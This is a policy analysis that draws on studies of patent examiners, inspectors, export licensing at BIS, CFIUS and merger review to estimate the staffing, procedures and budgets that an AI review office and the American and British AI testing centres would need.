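Staff who learn the job under pressure, or under an unusually strict or lenient director, may keep deciding cases the same way after conditions change. Frakes and Wasserman (2016) tested this in *Patent Office Cohorts* by grouping patent examiners by hiring year.

Between 2002 and 2012, patent examiners hired in 1993 granted 84% of the applications they decided, while those hired in 2007 granted 48%. Much of this gap arose because the 1993 recruits had more seniority, and so less time per case, and decided many of their cases in earlier years, when grant rates were higher. After controlling for these factors, field of technology and the length of each examiner's career, Frakes and Wasserman found a gap of about 11 percentage points, roughly a third of the original.

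They attribute the difference between groups of examiners to the prevailing attitude at the office when each group arrived. In the 1990s the office treated applicants as customers and checked few of the patents it granted. A quality campaign then more than doubled the number of staff whose main job was to review examiners' work, and the head of the examiners' union recalled colleagues becoming afraid to allow applications. A new director reversed this approach in 2009, telling all examiners that "Patent quality does not equal rejection." Examiners hired in the strict years granted patents less often than those hired before or after them.

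The timing of the quality campaign only loosely matches the differences between recruits. The largest single drop, about 5 points, came between the 2002 and 2003 recruits, yet the office introduced most of the campaign at the end of 2003 and during 2004. Many of the 2003 recruits would have been in the job for several months before they encountered it. The office may also have hired different kinds of people in different years. Frakes and Wasserman checked whether a weak job market had brought in abler recruits who were better at finding grounds for refusal, and found that unemployment did not rise and fall with the differences.

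A change in training provides a sharper test. Until 2006, new examiners had two or three weeks of formal instruction and then started on real applications under a supervisor. That year the office hired more people than its senior examiners could train, so it opened an academy with an eight-month course. About half of the 1,218 recruits of 2006 attended the academy, while the rest had the old two weeks of instruction. The academy group's grant rate was later 2.3 percentage points lower. The office had chosen who attended by field, sending software examiners to the academy and textile examiners straight to work, so the comparison depends on how well the analysis adjusts for differences between fields. The result is significant at the 1% level in one version of the analysis and only at the 10% level in another.

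Frakes and Wasserman interpret this to mean that longer training passes on the office's current attitude more thoroughly, whatever that attitude is, rather than that it makes reviewers more rigorous. The academy opened in a strict period, so its graduates were strict. The data don't show that they were right more often.

An examiner's decisions can still change after the first year. The 1993 recruits also granted less often during the strict years, though still more often than the newcomers. Hiring year explains only about a fifth of the lasting differences between individual examiners.

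An established review agency has several generations of staff, whose different habits partly offset one another. A new AI office may recruit most of its staff within a year or two, under one director and one set of political expectations. If patent examiners are a guide, a later director who wanted stricter or more lenient reviews could change how that group works, but less than how new recruits work. The founding group would probably also train later recruits. Early cases therefore deserve more care than their number suggests, and this is also a reason not to let an office learn its routines during a rush of filings. The persistence of early habits also complicates Toner and Fist's idea of starting a new body on a modest task such as keeping a register, because staff who spend their first years accepting filings may find it hard to start refusing them.

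### Colleagues who compare notes, and reviewers who send memos

Differences between reviewers matter to applicants even when the average decision is sound. Two American studies tested ways of reducing them, with opposite results.

Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, ran a randomised trial with the public health department of Seattle and King County. Half of the department's food safety inspectors took part in peer review for about four months. They visited restaurants in pairs, scored them separately and then discussed their differences. The department used these disagreements to find the parts of the health code that caused the most trouble, and wrote guidance on them during weekly meetings.

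Inspectors looking at the same kitchen disagreed more often than they agreed. After returning to solo inspections, inspectors in the peer review group recorded more violations than the control group, and their scores seemed to vary less from one inspector to another. Because assignment was random, the programme very probably caused the change. However, the trial covered only one department for a short period, and the higher count may not be more accurate, since inspectors who expect to discuss a kitchen with a colleague may simply write more down.

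For more than a decade, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed claims for veterans' benefits, randomly selected a small share of its judges' draft decisions for review by a separate team of lawyers. If the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo, and the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho et al., 2019) compared the selected drafts with the rest and found that review made no appreciable difference to how many veterans appealed or how often the higher court sent decisions back.

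They trace this failure to the programme's second purpose, which was to calculate an official accuracy score for the Board. Flagging every doubtful ruling would have lowered that score, so the review team had reason to raise only clear errors, while the court reversed decisions for many others. King County's inspectors had no such score. They also carried what they learned into every later inspection, whereas a judge could treat a memo as a correction to the one draft it concerned.

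If judges wrote more carefully because the team might pick any draft, the unchecked decisions would have improved too, and the second comparison, between checked and unchecked decisions, would miss that benefit. The study therefore shows that checking a particular draft did little for that draft, but it is weaker evidence of how the judges would have behaved with no quality review at all. The two programmes also differed in so many ways, from the work itself to the measure of success, that nobody can be sure which difference mattered.

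Even so, an AI office could copy King County's method for fairly little money. Two testers could each assess the same model's safeguards, or two case officers could each decide whether a filing is complete, before seeing the other's answer. Their disagreements would show where the office's guidance is vague. The Board's experience suggests keeping this exercise separate from any accuracy figure the office reports to its legislature.

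### Cases the agency never sees

Better reviewing has no effect on cases that never reach the agency. American merger law requires companies to notify the government before closing a large deal, and an amendment in early 2001 sharply raised the size threshold. The agencies could still challenge the newly exempt mergers but no longer received advance notice of them.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compares deals that the amendment newly exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, while investigations of the larger deals changed little. Mergers between direct competitors then became more common among the exempt deals, which suggests that companies responded to the change. The study does not establish how many of these mergers raised prices or harmed customers. Some may have been harmless deals that went ahead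 because they became cheaper to complete.

This evidence applies almost directly to mergers between AI companies, which the same agencies review under the same law. For models, it suggests that an agency will rarely use a power to investigate after release unless a filing helps it decide what to investigate. If a legislature raises a computing threshold to keep a small AI office from being overworked, oversight of models below the threshold will probably almost disappear, even if the office keeps its legal powers over them. Developers may also keep models just under the threshold, because they can sometimes get similar performance from less training, whereas merging companies cannot easily shrink a deal to escape notification.

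A lower threshold also has a drawback, because each extra filing delays review of the others. One compromise is to require only a very brief notice for models below the main threshold, with no review unless an officer asks for one. Wollmann's evidence supports requiring the notice, because the loss of information changed what the agencies did, but it cannot show how brief a notice could be and still work.

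### More staff and more inspections

The obvious remedy for an overloaded agency is to enlarge it. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) found that the White House office that reviews other agencies' draft regulations took longer when it had less capacity for its workload. This is a correlation over many years and several presidencies. An administration that dislikes regulation might both cut the office's budget and want slower reviews, and the analysis can only partly separate the effect of capacity from the effect of those preferences.

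Drug approval data show a similar pattern. In Carpenter and colleagues' models, each additional employee at the FDA's drug centre is associated with an increase of about 0.1% in the monthly chance of approval, so 100 more employees would be associated with an increase of roughly 10%. Rounding in the published figure alone means the increase for 100 employees could be anywhere from 5% to 16%. The centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Both studies show that a larger staff made decisions faster, but neither shows that the decisions were better.

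*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which the state's environmental regulator inspected a random group of industrial plants far more often than usual. These plants complied only slightly better than the others.

The researchers attribute this to the programme assigning its extra visits at random. When inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated on the plants they suspected of polluting most, and they found more extreme violations. The researchers estimate that a targeted inspection reduced pollution much more than a randomly assigned one, but this estimate depends on the assumptions in their model of the regulator's choices as well as on the experiment. The model also indicates that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its targeting could still have improved considerably.

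For an AI agency, this makes triage at least as valuable as extra inspectors. An officer who knows which data centre operators have changed owners, or which developers' earlier filings left gaps, can get more from one visit than a newcomer with a random list. Random checks can still help an agency find problems it did not suspect, a benefit that the average effect on compliance does not capture. The agency might therefore reserve a few inspections for cases that triage marked as safe.

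### How far the findings carry over

Researchers could study these agencies because they all handle long runs of similar cases. A frontier AI office might receive two models a month. To test whether a cut in review time had raised its approval rate by 19 percentage points, the largest effect in the patent study, it would need about 100 cases before the cut and 100 after it, or more than eight years of filings. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting an effect as small as that of the patent academy would take about 7,000 cases in each group, or nearly six centuries of filings at the same pace. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the cases as independent, even though successive models from one developer are not.

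Some questions need far fewer cases. If two reviewers separately assess 20 filings and disagree on half of them, their true rate of disagreement is probably between 28% and 72%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show a serious problem. The office can use archived filings instead of waiting for new ones. It can also plant a known flaw in a practice file and see which reviewers find it under a short time limit.

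Measuring outcomes is a harder obstacle than sample size. Patent owners decide within four years whether to renew, and doctors report bad reactions to drugs, though inconsistently. A frontier model may be out of use before anyone traces a harm to it, and its successor may have different weaknesses. When problems emerged with a drug, the FDA could correct the label and learn which approvals had been hasty. An AI office that attached the wrong safeguards to a model might never find out, especially if developers and users didn't report incidents.

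The patent and drug estimates should indicate which effects to watch for in model review, but not how large they will be. Whatever is under review, reviewers who are short of time skip the most laborious checks, and an agency that loses money by being late will rush as the deadline approaches. The effect of early habits is less certain to carry over. Patent examiners apply fairly stable legal standards for decades, while a model tester whose methods are obsolete in a year may have to give up old habits whether or not the office asks. Peer review might help more than it did in King County, because AI testers have no settled code to fall back on, but two testers might also agree with each other and both be wrong.

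Compute deals are much closer to the cases in these studies. Agencies with decades of records review large numbers of export licence applications and merger filings under written rules. An export bureau could randomly assign applications of similar difficulty to its officers and compare their decisions, or vary the time allowed for low-risk cases. It would mainly lack a reliable way to learn where the chips ended up.

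## Records and audits of agencies that already review exports, investments and mergers

BIS processed about 30,500 export licence applications in 2025. No AI office will handle that many cases for years, so the bureau's annual reports, budget papers and audits are an unusually full record of how complicated new rules, more work and a change of political leaders affect a review system. CFIUS and the merger authorities handle far fewer cases, work to different deadlines and, unlike BIS, charge filing fees.

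### Ninety days for an export licence

Export licences still follow the timetable that President Clinton set in *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), better known as Executive Order 12981. Each stage has its own time limit, and the limits add up to 90 days for a case that goes through every stage.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 days |
| Referral | Defense, Energy and State each make a recommendation | 30 days |
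| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The President | 5 days to appeal |

A department's first appeal must come from an official whose post requires Senate confirmation, and later appeals must come from the head of the department. Few disputes get that far. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 went on to the assistant secretaries.

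An application can take well over 90 days without breaking the limit, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials abroad check the recipient, and during some consultations with other governments. The order is also much stricter with the other departments than with BIS. A department that misses its 30-day deadline can no longer object, but if BIS misses the overall limit, the order gives the exporter no right to enforce it in court.

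The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) record on a simpler task suggests that such a time limit may have little effect. Exporters can ask BIS how its rules classify a product, which helps determine whether they need a licence. Under BIS regulations, the answer should take 14 days, but in fiscal 2023 it took 201 days on average.

### Longer waits for fewer applications

In fiscal 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 85% of export license applications, refused 2% and returned the other 13% without a decision. Applications took an average of 38 days. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 does not break down outcomes, but it puts the average for calendar 2025 at 62 days. Most of the increase came before 2025, since the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's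 senior Democrat, presented the increase as a failure of the bureau's current leaders.

The chip rules probably contributed to the licensing delays. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024), a BIS director said other departments were still learning the complex new chip controls and so disagreed about licences more often. If she was right, the remote-access rule of November 2026 could slow licensing again while officers learn to apply it.

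The average for 2025 was nearly unchanged, even though applications fell by 15% that year, according to a person familiar with the bureau cited in Bloomberg's investigation (*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, published in TTNews). In the queueing model, a lighter load shortens the wait unless the team also slows down, so the unchanged average suggests that the bureau slowed down. A 43-day government shutdown explains some of the slowdown, but two other people told Bloomberg that the number of applications processed fell by roughly 25%. If both figures are right, and the bureau was keeping up in 2024, it ended 2025 with about 4,000 more open cases than it started with. Warren has asked BIS how many applications it received, and the answer would show whether this estimate is close.

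An average of finished cases also leaves out pending ones, so an agency could hold its hardest applications indefinitely without changing the figure. Exporters' accounts suggest that BIS has held some applications for a long time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters early in 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56% reported an average of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported one within the 90-day limit.

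These firms are not typical exporters, since about two-thirds are in the semiconductor industry, they received the survey through trade associations, and those with a grievance had the most reason to reply. Industry data cited by Bloomberg put the figure lower, at 76 days, for chip exports to allied countries in the first half of 2025. In a separate survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 30% of companies thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, and 47% thought the other export-control agencies did.

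More licensing officers would not shorten all of these waits. Several firms told CSIS that their applications for China seemed stuck at the final stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy. BIS also put applications on hold in February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), and Bloomberg's sources say the pause lasted months.

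Those sources also say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, so even if he spent eight hours a day on nothing else, he would have less than five minutes for each. The person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that closer control from the top had not caused a backlog, and a White House spokesman defended it as an end to "rubberstamping". Even if this control causes no delay, it weakens the appeal process. The under secretary also decides appeals, so an exporter could be appealing to the official who blocked its licence.

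### More money, but not for licensing

The bureau's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, an increase of about half after inflation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the bureau used the money in *Export Controls* (2025). Funded posts rose from 403 to 585, with most of the new posts going to enforcement and to an office created in 2022 to protect technology supply chains. Export Administration, the unit that decides licence applications, went from 217 posts to 218, although the bureau processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013.

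BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016. It stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017, and by the time GAO asked about it, the employees who had worked on it had left. GAO also found that the bureau's workload measures include the number of cases but not the time each kind of case takes. Without those times, nobody can calculate how many officers the bureau needs.

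Then many of its experienced staff left. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had gone by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and nine of the managers who left had been at BIS for a decade or more. The bureau also lost the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. The person familiar with its operations described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they worked.

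In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials learn a job thoroughly if they expect to keep it and to have real influence over decisions. Both expectations seem weaker at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) than they used to be.

Neither GAO nor the bureau's 2026 budget testimony reports how many licensing officers understand advanced chips or cloud computing. Some exporters complained to CSIS that the bureau had too little semiconductor expertise. The nearest official figure comes from Kessler (2026), who asked Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* for 38 more engineers and technical experts, costing $11.7 million, or about $308,000 per post. They would sit in the licensing unit but mainly support enforcement. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that they would also serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases.

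The same request would raise the number of enforcement posts from 299 to 669. BIS sought $450 million in total for 2027, up from $235 million the year before (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). If Congress agreed, BIS would become much better at pursuing illegal chip shipments, but the officers who decide applications would gain far less.

The supply-chain office shows how slowly a new unit can grow even inside an old agency. Congress's 2023 budget funded 104 posts there. The office had 11 full-time employees when that fiscal year began and 32 when it ended. It later grew to about 85, and by April 2026 about half of them had left or been pushed out, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. A legislature that funds an AI office should therefore expect hiring to lag well behind funding.

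### Scattered files and unfinished checks

An export application passes between poorly connected computer systems. BIS processes it on an unclassified system, sends it to the other departments through a classified one, and keeps reports on foreign recipients on a separate classified website that only a few officials outside BIS can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they sometimes did not know such a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusal just to trigger the dispute process, in which BIS has to share what it knows. Some of the disputes in the official statistics are therefore requests for documents, and they add to the delay.

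The Defense Department identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the transaction. That explanation may be correct, but Defense officials learned of the changes only by chance, when they searched old licences for precedents. BIS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to consult the other departments before changing their conditions.

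BIS did worse at following up after shipment. Its officers abroad visit some recipients to check that the goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts to Combat...* (2026) found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had opened for China and Hong Kong over five years were still open. In 23 cases, nobody had made the visit. For most of the other 76, officers had made the visit, but staff had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, which should take five or ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

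Some of the unprocessed results were bad. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put the Chinese companies on the bureau's watch list, so a licensing officer handling a new application from one of them might have seen no warning. In five cases, staff had failed to open an investigation. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors. A supervisor partly blamed the case system, which cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so officials have to open the records one by one to find them. BIS agreed to monitor the checks more closely, but it plans to replace the system eventually rather than add alerts now. A month earlier, an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus had found similar gaps, including undocumented procedures for these checks.

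The Johor licence in the earlier example limits one tenant's computing power, and enforcing that limit would depend on this kind of follow-up. An agency that cannot keep track of 642 visits over five years would struggle to monitor such conditions at dozens of data centres.

### Short and long filings for foreign investments

Foreign investors can file either a short declaration or a full notice with CFIUS. The committee has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. A full notice starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can add a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15 days, after which the President has 15 days to decide.

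Applicants do some of the triage themselves by choosing between the short declaration and the full notice. An investor with a simple deal saves time and money by filing a declaration, while one with a difficult deal has reason to start with the notice, because it could lose a month on a declaration and still have to file the notice. An AI office could offer developers the same choice if it were willing to send back unsuitable short filings.

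If a CFIUS review runs out of time, the parties can withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the legal deadlines. This gives CFIUS longer to negotiate and lets the parties avoid a refusal. The committee can therefore meet every deadline on a deal that takes most of a year.

These negotiations often end in a mitigation agreement, which lets the deal proceed on conditions. For a data centre, the agreement might restrict who can enter the building or see customers' data, require a government-approved security officer, and make the company pay an outside auditor. By 2023 CFIUS was monitoring more than 200 agreements. Many agreements last for years, so the monitoring work accumulates even when new filings fall.

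The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 created the declaration and brought more kinds of investment under CFIUS review. To help CFIUS handle the added work, the Act let its member departments hire staff directly, without the usual civil-service competition. It also allowed a filing fee of up to 1% of the deal's value or $300,000, whichever was lower. The Treasury began charging fees for full notices in 2020 and left declarations free.

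CFIUS's caseload rose quickly, from 229 notices in 2018 to 286 notices and 154 declarations in 2022, then fell to 209 notices and 116 declarations in 2024. It is harder to tell whether staffing kept pace, because each member department employs its own CFIUS reviewers. Direct hiring removes one source of delay, but the government still has to compete with law firms and technology companies for recruits, who also need security clearances.

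### A second request in merger cases

After notifying the American authorities of a merger, the companies usually have to wait 30 days. If the reviewing agency wants a closer look, it must issue a second request within that time, which is a long demand for internal documents, data and written answers. The companies then cannot complete the deal until they have complied, which often takes months, and normally waited another 30 days. In fiscal 2023, companies reported 1,805 deals and the two agencies issued 37 second requests, about one for every 49 deals.

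A second request lets the agency postpone the default rule, which favours the companies, and the length of the delay depends largely on how fast the companies answer. A similar power would partly meet Khan's objection to OpenAI's blueprint, which was that models would be released unevaluated when the testing centre was busy. But someone would still have to read the first filing closely enough to know what to ask, and an overloaded agency might send second requests just to gain time.

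Merger authorities assemble a team for each major case. Lawyers who know the industry usually lead it, and economists estimate how the deal would affect prices and competition. The FTC has had an Office of Technology since 2023, whose technologists can join a case when the lawyers need to understand a product. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a data and technology unit that plays a similar role. This arrangement lets one engineer help several teams. The lawyers collect evidence knowing that they may have to defend their case before a judge or tribunal.

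Merger fees rise with the size of the deal, from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $2 million, and the revenue from them fluctuates with the market. Companies reported 3,520 deals in fiscal 2021, almost twice as many as two years later, but a large investigation or lawsuit can continue through such a drop. Fee revenue would be even less steady for an office that reviews frontier models, because it would have only about five developers to charge. If its budget depended on fees, the office could lose several reviewers if one developer stopped filing, so a legislature might prefer to collect the fees but set the budget separately.

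### What older agencies bring to AI cases

Established reviewers can take on a new kind of case with the procedures they already have. BIS did this in 2020, when it took over export licensing for many firearms from the State Department. By fiscal 2023 firearms accounted for 6,107 applications, about 16% of the total, and the licensing unit had hardly any more posts than a decade before. The bureau handled them with its existing filing system, timetable and appeal process. Average waits rose by more than half soon afterwards, though, and the extra work may have left less capacity for the chip rules.

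Confidentiality protections are probably the most valuable thing a new AI office lacks. American law restricts what officials may disclose from export applications, CFIUS filings and merger notifications, and companies have seen agencies apply those limits for decades. A developer that must hand over the design of an unreleased model, or a list of its weaknesses, will want the same protection, and without it has good reason to send as little as possible.

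Precedents and templates save time and make decisions more consistent. Licensing officers can look up earlier licences for the same recipient and reuse standard conditions, whose wording their lawyers have often defended before. Templates also need to be kept up to date. The conditions that BIS removed conflicted with a 2014 memorandum on standard terms. Defense officials called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and were not sure the other departments had ever agreed to it.

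Reviewers in different departments also know one another. BIS works with Defense, Energy and State on licences and takes part in CFIUS reviews, so its officers may already have dealt with a data centre's owner. The executive order sets out who must respond to whom, by when, and what happens if they disagree. A new AI office would have to negotiate these arrangements with the intelligence agencies and other regulators, perhaps during its first urgent case.

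### Whether the decisions were right

In at least one check of BIS's licensing decisions, auditors sampled 76 of 17,801 approved licences for China and found none that broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the sample was random, the true share of improper approvals was very probably below 4%, which could still mean almost 700 licences. The auditors checked whether officers had followed the rules, so they would not have caught a properly approved licence whose buyer passed the chips to an army.

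Approval and refusal counts mostly reflect policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that pose security concerns. The bureau granted only 16 between April and December 2025. Kessler calls the earlier practice rubber-stamping, though the exporters in the CSIS survey might consider the later one obstruction. Readers cannot tell from the totals which licences did harm, or which refusals merely sent a customer to a foreign supplier.

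Penalty totals are also hard to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that they rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This could reflect stronger enforcement, more violations, or a few large cases closing that year. A single $95 million penalty made up 88% of the administrative fines for 2025. Basic figures can also be wrong. In its 2023 report, BIS gives 391 returned firearms applications as 46.4% of 6,107, when the true share is 6.4%.

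Members of Congress have asked for more data on export licensing, mainly on how quickly licences are processed. A House bill would require quarterly reports on licence processing. A law passed in 2025 comes closer to measuring outcomes because it requires annual reports on licences for listed companies and on end-use checks, according to the law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

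End-use checks by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are the best available source on where goods end up, but BIS targets shipments it already finds suspicious. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,786 checks after shipment and only 54 before granting a licence. To estimate how often its approvals go wrong, BIS would also have to visit a random sample of the recipients it considered safe and finish the paperwork afterwards.

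## Budgets, staff and hiring at the American and British AI testing centres

BIS has decades of experience with casework but too few engineers. The American and British AI testing centres, by contrast, started with orders to hire AI specialists and had no filings to decide. In November 2023, the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. That same month, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into UK AISI, inside its science and technology department. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not regulate AI effectively until they understood it better.

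### What Congress has funded

CAISSI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, counts $10 million from that year's appropriation and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. A November 2026 Associated Press report for ABC News put the budget at $10 million a year, which matches the appropriation without the loan.

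President Trump signed that appropriation into law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The negotiators told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million.

| Amount | Source | Position in late 2026 |
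|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Law since January 2026, as a maximum |
| About $5 million a year | Technology Modernization Fund loan | Covered fiscal 2025 and 2026 only |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Congress has not decided |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | A House committee took up the bill in June 2026 |

The $27 million request is made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for new work, including faster testing of frontier models and more evaluations of Chinese ones. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill on 13 May in a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The Senate committee has written its own version. The House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research outside local projects, according to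 a summary by the committee's Democrats, and the full request would take less than 4% of that. NIST could therefore afford the larger centre under either bill if its leaders, or Congress, ranked it above other research.

Neither bill is law. In November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that agencies were running on stopgap funding until 11 December and that the 2027 amounts remained unsettled. Stopgaps usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate. The loan ran out in September, so the centre may have been operating on about $10 million a year since then, a third less than before, unless NIST found money elsewhere. A smaller budget could explain why none of the six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, last updated on the final day of fiscal 2026, is hiring, though NIST gives no reason.

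The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act reflects a procedural limit rather than an estimate of need. House members wanted something closer to $100 million, the sum in the draft Great American AI Act, according to Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But House rules bar a bill from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, which for the centre was $20 million. The bill would also write the centre's existing duties into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more authority. Even if Congress passed the bill, it would only authorise the $20 million, and appropriators would still have to provide the money.

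At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to establish the American centre in law, estimated that it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. The White House science adviser agreed that more resources would help.

### What a testing centre costs

IFP published a cost model in May 2026 that shows roughly what such sums would buy. It estimates the cost of two versions of the centre, based on the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it. A "limited" centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of the most serious risks and write baseline standards. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million a year, would carry out every task, test more often and work more closely with the intelligence agencies.

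The model starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration, which gives about $350,000 per employee. The multiplier comes from NIST's own accounts. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that total another 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing:

$195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000 per employee

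Dividing the two budgets by this figure implies about 57 employees for the limited centre and 184 for the equipped one. The table shows how the total changes with headcount and pay. The third column follows IFP's method, which raises every other cost in proportion to salaries, while the last column keeps the other costs per employee fixed.

| Employees | Average salary | Total if other costs rise with pay | Total if other costs stay fixed |
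|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (limited) | $195,200 | $26 million | $26 million |
| 100 | $195,200 | $46 million | $46 million |
| 184 (equipped) | $195,200 | $84 million | $84 million |
| 184 | $244,000 | $105 million | $93 million |
| 184 | $390,400 | $168 million | $120 million |

Ten more employees would cost about $4.6 million. For pay rises, the last column is probably more accurate, since office costs don't rise with salaries. Using that column, doubling everyone's salary would add about $36 million, while doubling only the 30 most senior researchers' salaries would add about $6 million. The pay ceiling therefore saves the government little money compared with the value of the people it may lose.

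IFP applies one salary to all staff and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists. That salary may also be too high as an average. The centre advertised a research scientist post at $120,579 to $195,200 in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice of December 2025. If the average salary were the midpoint of that range, the equipped centre would cost about $68 million.

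The largest item is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Monitoring the field and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, sharing results and working with industry and other governments would cost $10.2 million, and bringing outside expertise into government would cost $3.5 million. These add up to $52 million, and the rest of the $84 million would pay for leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. Applying IFP's stated percentages and support-staff ratios gives a total of only $74 million to $79 million, so its "up to" $84 million is best treated as an upper estimate.

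IFP assumes a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so it expects the centre to need many engineers at first and fewer later. The assumption seems optimistic, because new models can make a hard test too easy within a year or two. If the engineers have to keep rebuilding tests, the centre cannot move them to running tests, and its budget would have to grow to cover both.

The equipped centre would cost about as much as UK AISI. This similarity supports IFP's estimate less than it appears to, because IFP consulted people at evaluation organisations and compared the centre's staffing with the British institute's. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. But an agency's workload depends on how many models it tests and how thoroughly, and both countries test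 models from largely the same companies.

### The missing lawyers and case officers

All these figures are for evaluation and standards work. The model includes no one to log filings, meet legal deadlines, draft enforceable conditions or defend a refusal on appeal, because the centre has no such duties.

If Congress gave the American centre those duties and it hired ten lawyers and 20 case officers, they would cost about $9 million a year at $308,000 per post, the rate BIS requested for its new engineers. At IFP's rate, excluding contractors and computing, they would cost about $12 million. This would add 11% to 14% to the equipped centre's budget, but more than a third to the limited centre's. The total of 30 staff is an assumption, but a small office could not reduce it in proportion to its caseload, because even one appeal takes several people.

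Congress is also unlikely to pay for case officers before there are cases. If an AI office then hired as slowly as BIS's supply-chain office did, it would have less than a third of its staff in place when the first filings arrived.

### How many people the centres have

Neither centre gives a headcount on its careers page, and the public comparisons are mostly ratios. In mid-2026, Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. In November, the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The funding ratios differ because Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press did not. The American budget is $15 million with the loan and $10 million without it, so the ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, or roughly £60 million to £67 million.

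$15 million would support about 33 people at IFP's full cost per employee, or about 41 if the average salary is in the middle of the advertised range. With three times the staff, UK AISI would have well over 100 people. These are estimates for fiscal 2026, and the true American figure could be higher if other agencies are lending staff at their own expense. At $10 million a year, the same calculation gives only 22 to 27 people, so the end of the loan could matter as much to the centre as any of the resignations in the news.

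If the British centre has nearly six times the American centre's money and only three or four times its staff, it spends more per employee. Judging by advertised pay, higher salaries do not seem to explain this, so the extra money probably goes to computing, outside research and contractors.

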